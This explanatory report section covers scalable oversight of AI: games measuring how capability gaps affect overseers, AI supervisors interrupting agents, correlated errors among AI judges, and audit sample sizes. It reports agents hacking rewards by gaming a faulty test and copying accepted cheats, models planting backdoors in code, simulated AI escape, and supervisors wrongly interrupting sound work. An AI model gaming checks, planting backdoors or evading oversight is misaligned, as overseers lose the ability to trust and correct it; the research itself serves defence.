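Skill at a game does not rise at the same rate as general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating the two. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters, which favours the overseer. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did, mainly because stronger models produced working backdoors more often, though these were no harder to spot.

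The fitted lines also allowed an estimate for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Four steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 66% of the time. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability were:

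| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after reading the arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one hidden enemy among six players by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's higher success rate is misleading, because a judge who picked at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

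These percentages are extrapolations from fitted lines, not forecasts for real systems. The experiments used models that are now well out of date and told them to act as adversaries, and people would have noticed many of the backdoors. The result that seems most likely to last is that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task, so developers would have to measure it separately for each kind of work they want to oversee.

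A more recent experiment, *ReplayRCA* (2026), tested five AI supervisors that watched other agents work and could interrupt them. It scored them on the damage they prevented, minus a penalty for interruptions. The two best, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prevented a net 29.1 and 27.5 points of damage. They also reasoned longest, writing about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens at each checkpoint, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Close review apparently takes time for AI systems too, though their owners can add capacity by paying for more computing.

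The supervisors wrongly interrupted the strongest agent in 16 of 90 cases where it was succeeding (18%), and weaker agents in 5 of 59 (8%). With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance, or supervisors may tend to mistake an unfamiliar but sound approach for a fault.

Developers have little experience of relying on such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production, and no research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Most of the experiments concern work that is too difficult for the overseer. Debate does little to help when there is simply too much work to review, because a human judge still has to read every transcript.

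### Shared errors

As with the two people who must confirm a biometric match, a second AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% when their misses are independent and 10% when they fail on the same items. In between, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share each misses and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical.

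*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among ten AI judges and found an average of 0.21 between pairs. At that correlation, 2.9% of faults would get past both reviewers, almost three times as many as if their errors were independent.

The loss grows with the size of the panel. For n judges with an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1) × r). At a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.6, and no panel can exceed 4.8. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating the judges as independent made one AI system look significantly better than another when the difference could have been chance.

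Choosing the best available models doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among those from the same developer or built on the same base. Using a different type of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically to make decisions made errors in many of the same cases.

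People can share an AI system's errors too. The testers in Anthropic's permission study caught few of the dangerous commands that its classifier had allowed. Wharton Human AI Research describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues in which hundreds of radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, though the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and didn't take into account that the predictions were often based on the same information they had. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker tool trained on different information could help them more.

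This is a reason for AI developers to give reviewers different evidence as well as different models. If one reviewer reads the code and another reads only the author's summary, a false statement in the summary can mislead the second without affecting the first. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing all the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers to find the mistakes they share. If another AI system supplies those answers, the shared mistakes may remain hidden.

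### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even a reviewer that catches almost everything may not contain a problem if agents learn from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty and rejected correct solutions. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed it or report the fault.

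When agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying, but only from 96% to 68%.

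In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared record, almost all of them marked as rejected. Of the 172 agents that saw one, 59 still cheated, probably because the rejected code showed them how to pass the test. A developer could remove rejected work from the record, but then agents couldn't learn from honest mistakes.

After an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that was marked as accepted in the record. A reviewer that approves the first cheat can therefore do more damage than its average detection rate suggests.

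The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this kind of cheating starts and spreads in ordinary use.

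### How many items an audit needs

People can check the whole arrangement, including the AI reviewers, by auditing a random sample of what it approves. The size of the sample limits what they can conclude. If a share p of items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items contain no faults is (1 − p)^n. To rule out an error rate with 95% confidence, auditors need a sample so large that a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance at that rate:

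(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. The table assumes that reviewing one item takes ten minutes.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |

Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take one person about two and a half years. If the developer replaced the model every month, 32 people would have to work full time to finish before the results were out of date.

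A sample with no errors is also hard to obtain. Even if the true error rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times lower than the target, a sample of 30,000 would contain at least one error about a quarter of the time. With one error, the auditors would need a sample of about 47,000 items to support the same conclusion.

The calculation assumes that auditors notice every fault. If they catch only a share d, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). At the 39% detection rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 77,000 items and 12,800 hours. Auditors' samples therefore need seeded errors too, to measure d and show how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

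Sampling has a great advantage over reviewing everything because the number of items needed hardly depends on total output. A sample of 30,000 supports the same conclusion about the error rate whether the total is one million items or 100 million. But an error rate that allows 100 errors in one million items allows 10,000 in 100 million. To keep the total number of errors below K, an organisation has to audit about 3/K of its output, or 3% for K = 100. Because this share is fixed, the hours of review again grow in proportion to output.

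The sample must also be random. Agents that copy one another produce errors in clusters, so auditors who read 100 items from each of 300 teams could easily miss the few teams where cheating is common. A random sample of all output avoids this problem, but it describes only the period it came from, and the cheating rate can change afterwards. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna agents from 44% to 96%.

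Audits are more practical for checking moderate error rates than for ruling out rare disasters. Suppose an AI reviewer approves 10,000 items a day. If people spent 50 hours reading 300 of them at random and found no faults, they could show that fewer than about 1% of the approved items were faulty. This would be a useful check on a system that drafts routine letters, but it would be inadequate where a single faulty item could shut down a power grid, because the reviewer could still be approving almost 100 faulty items a day.
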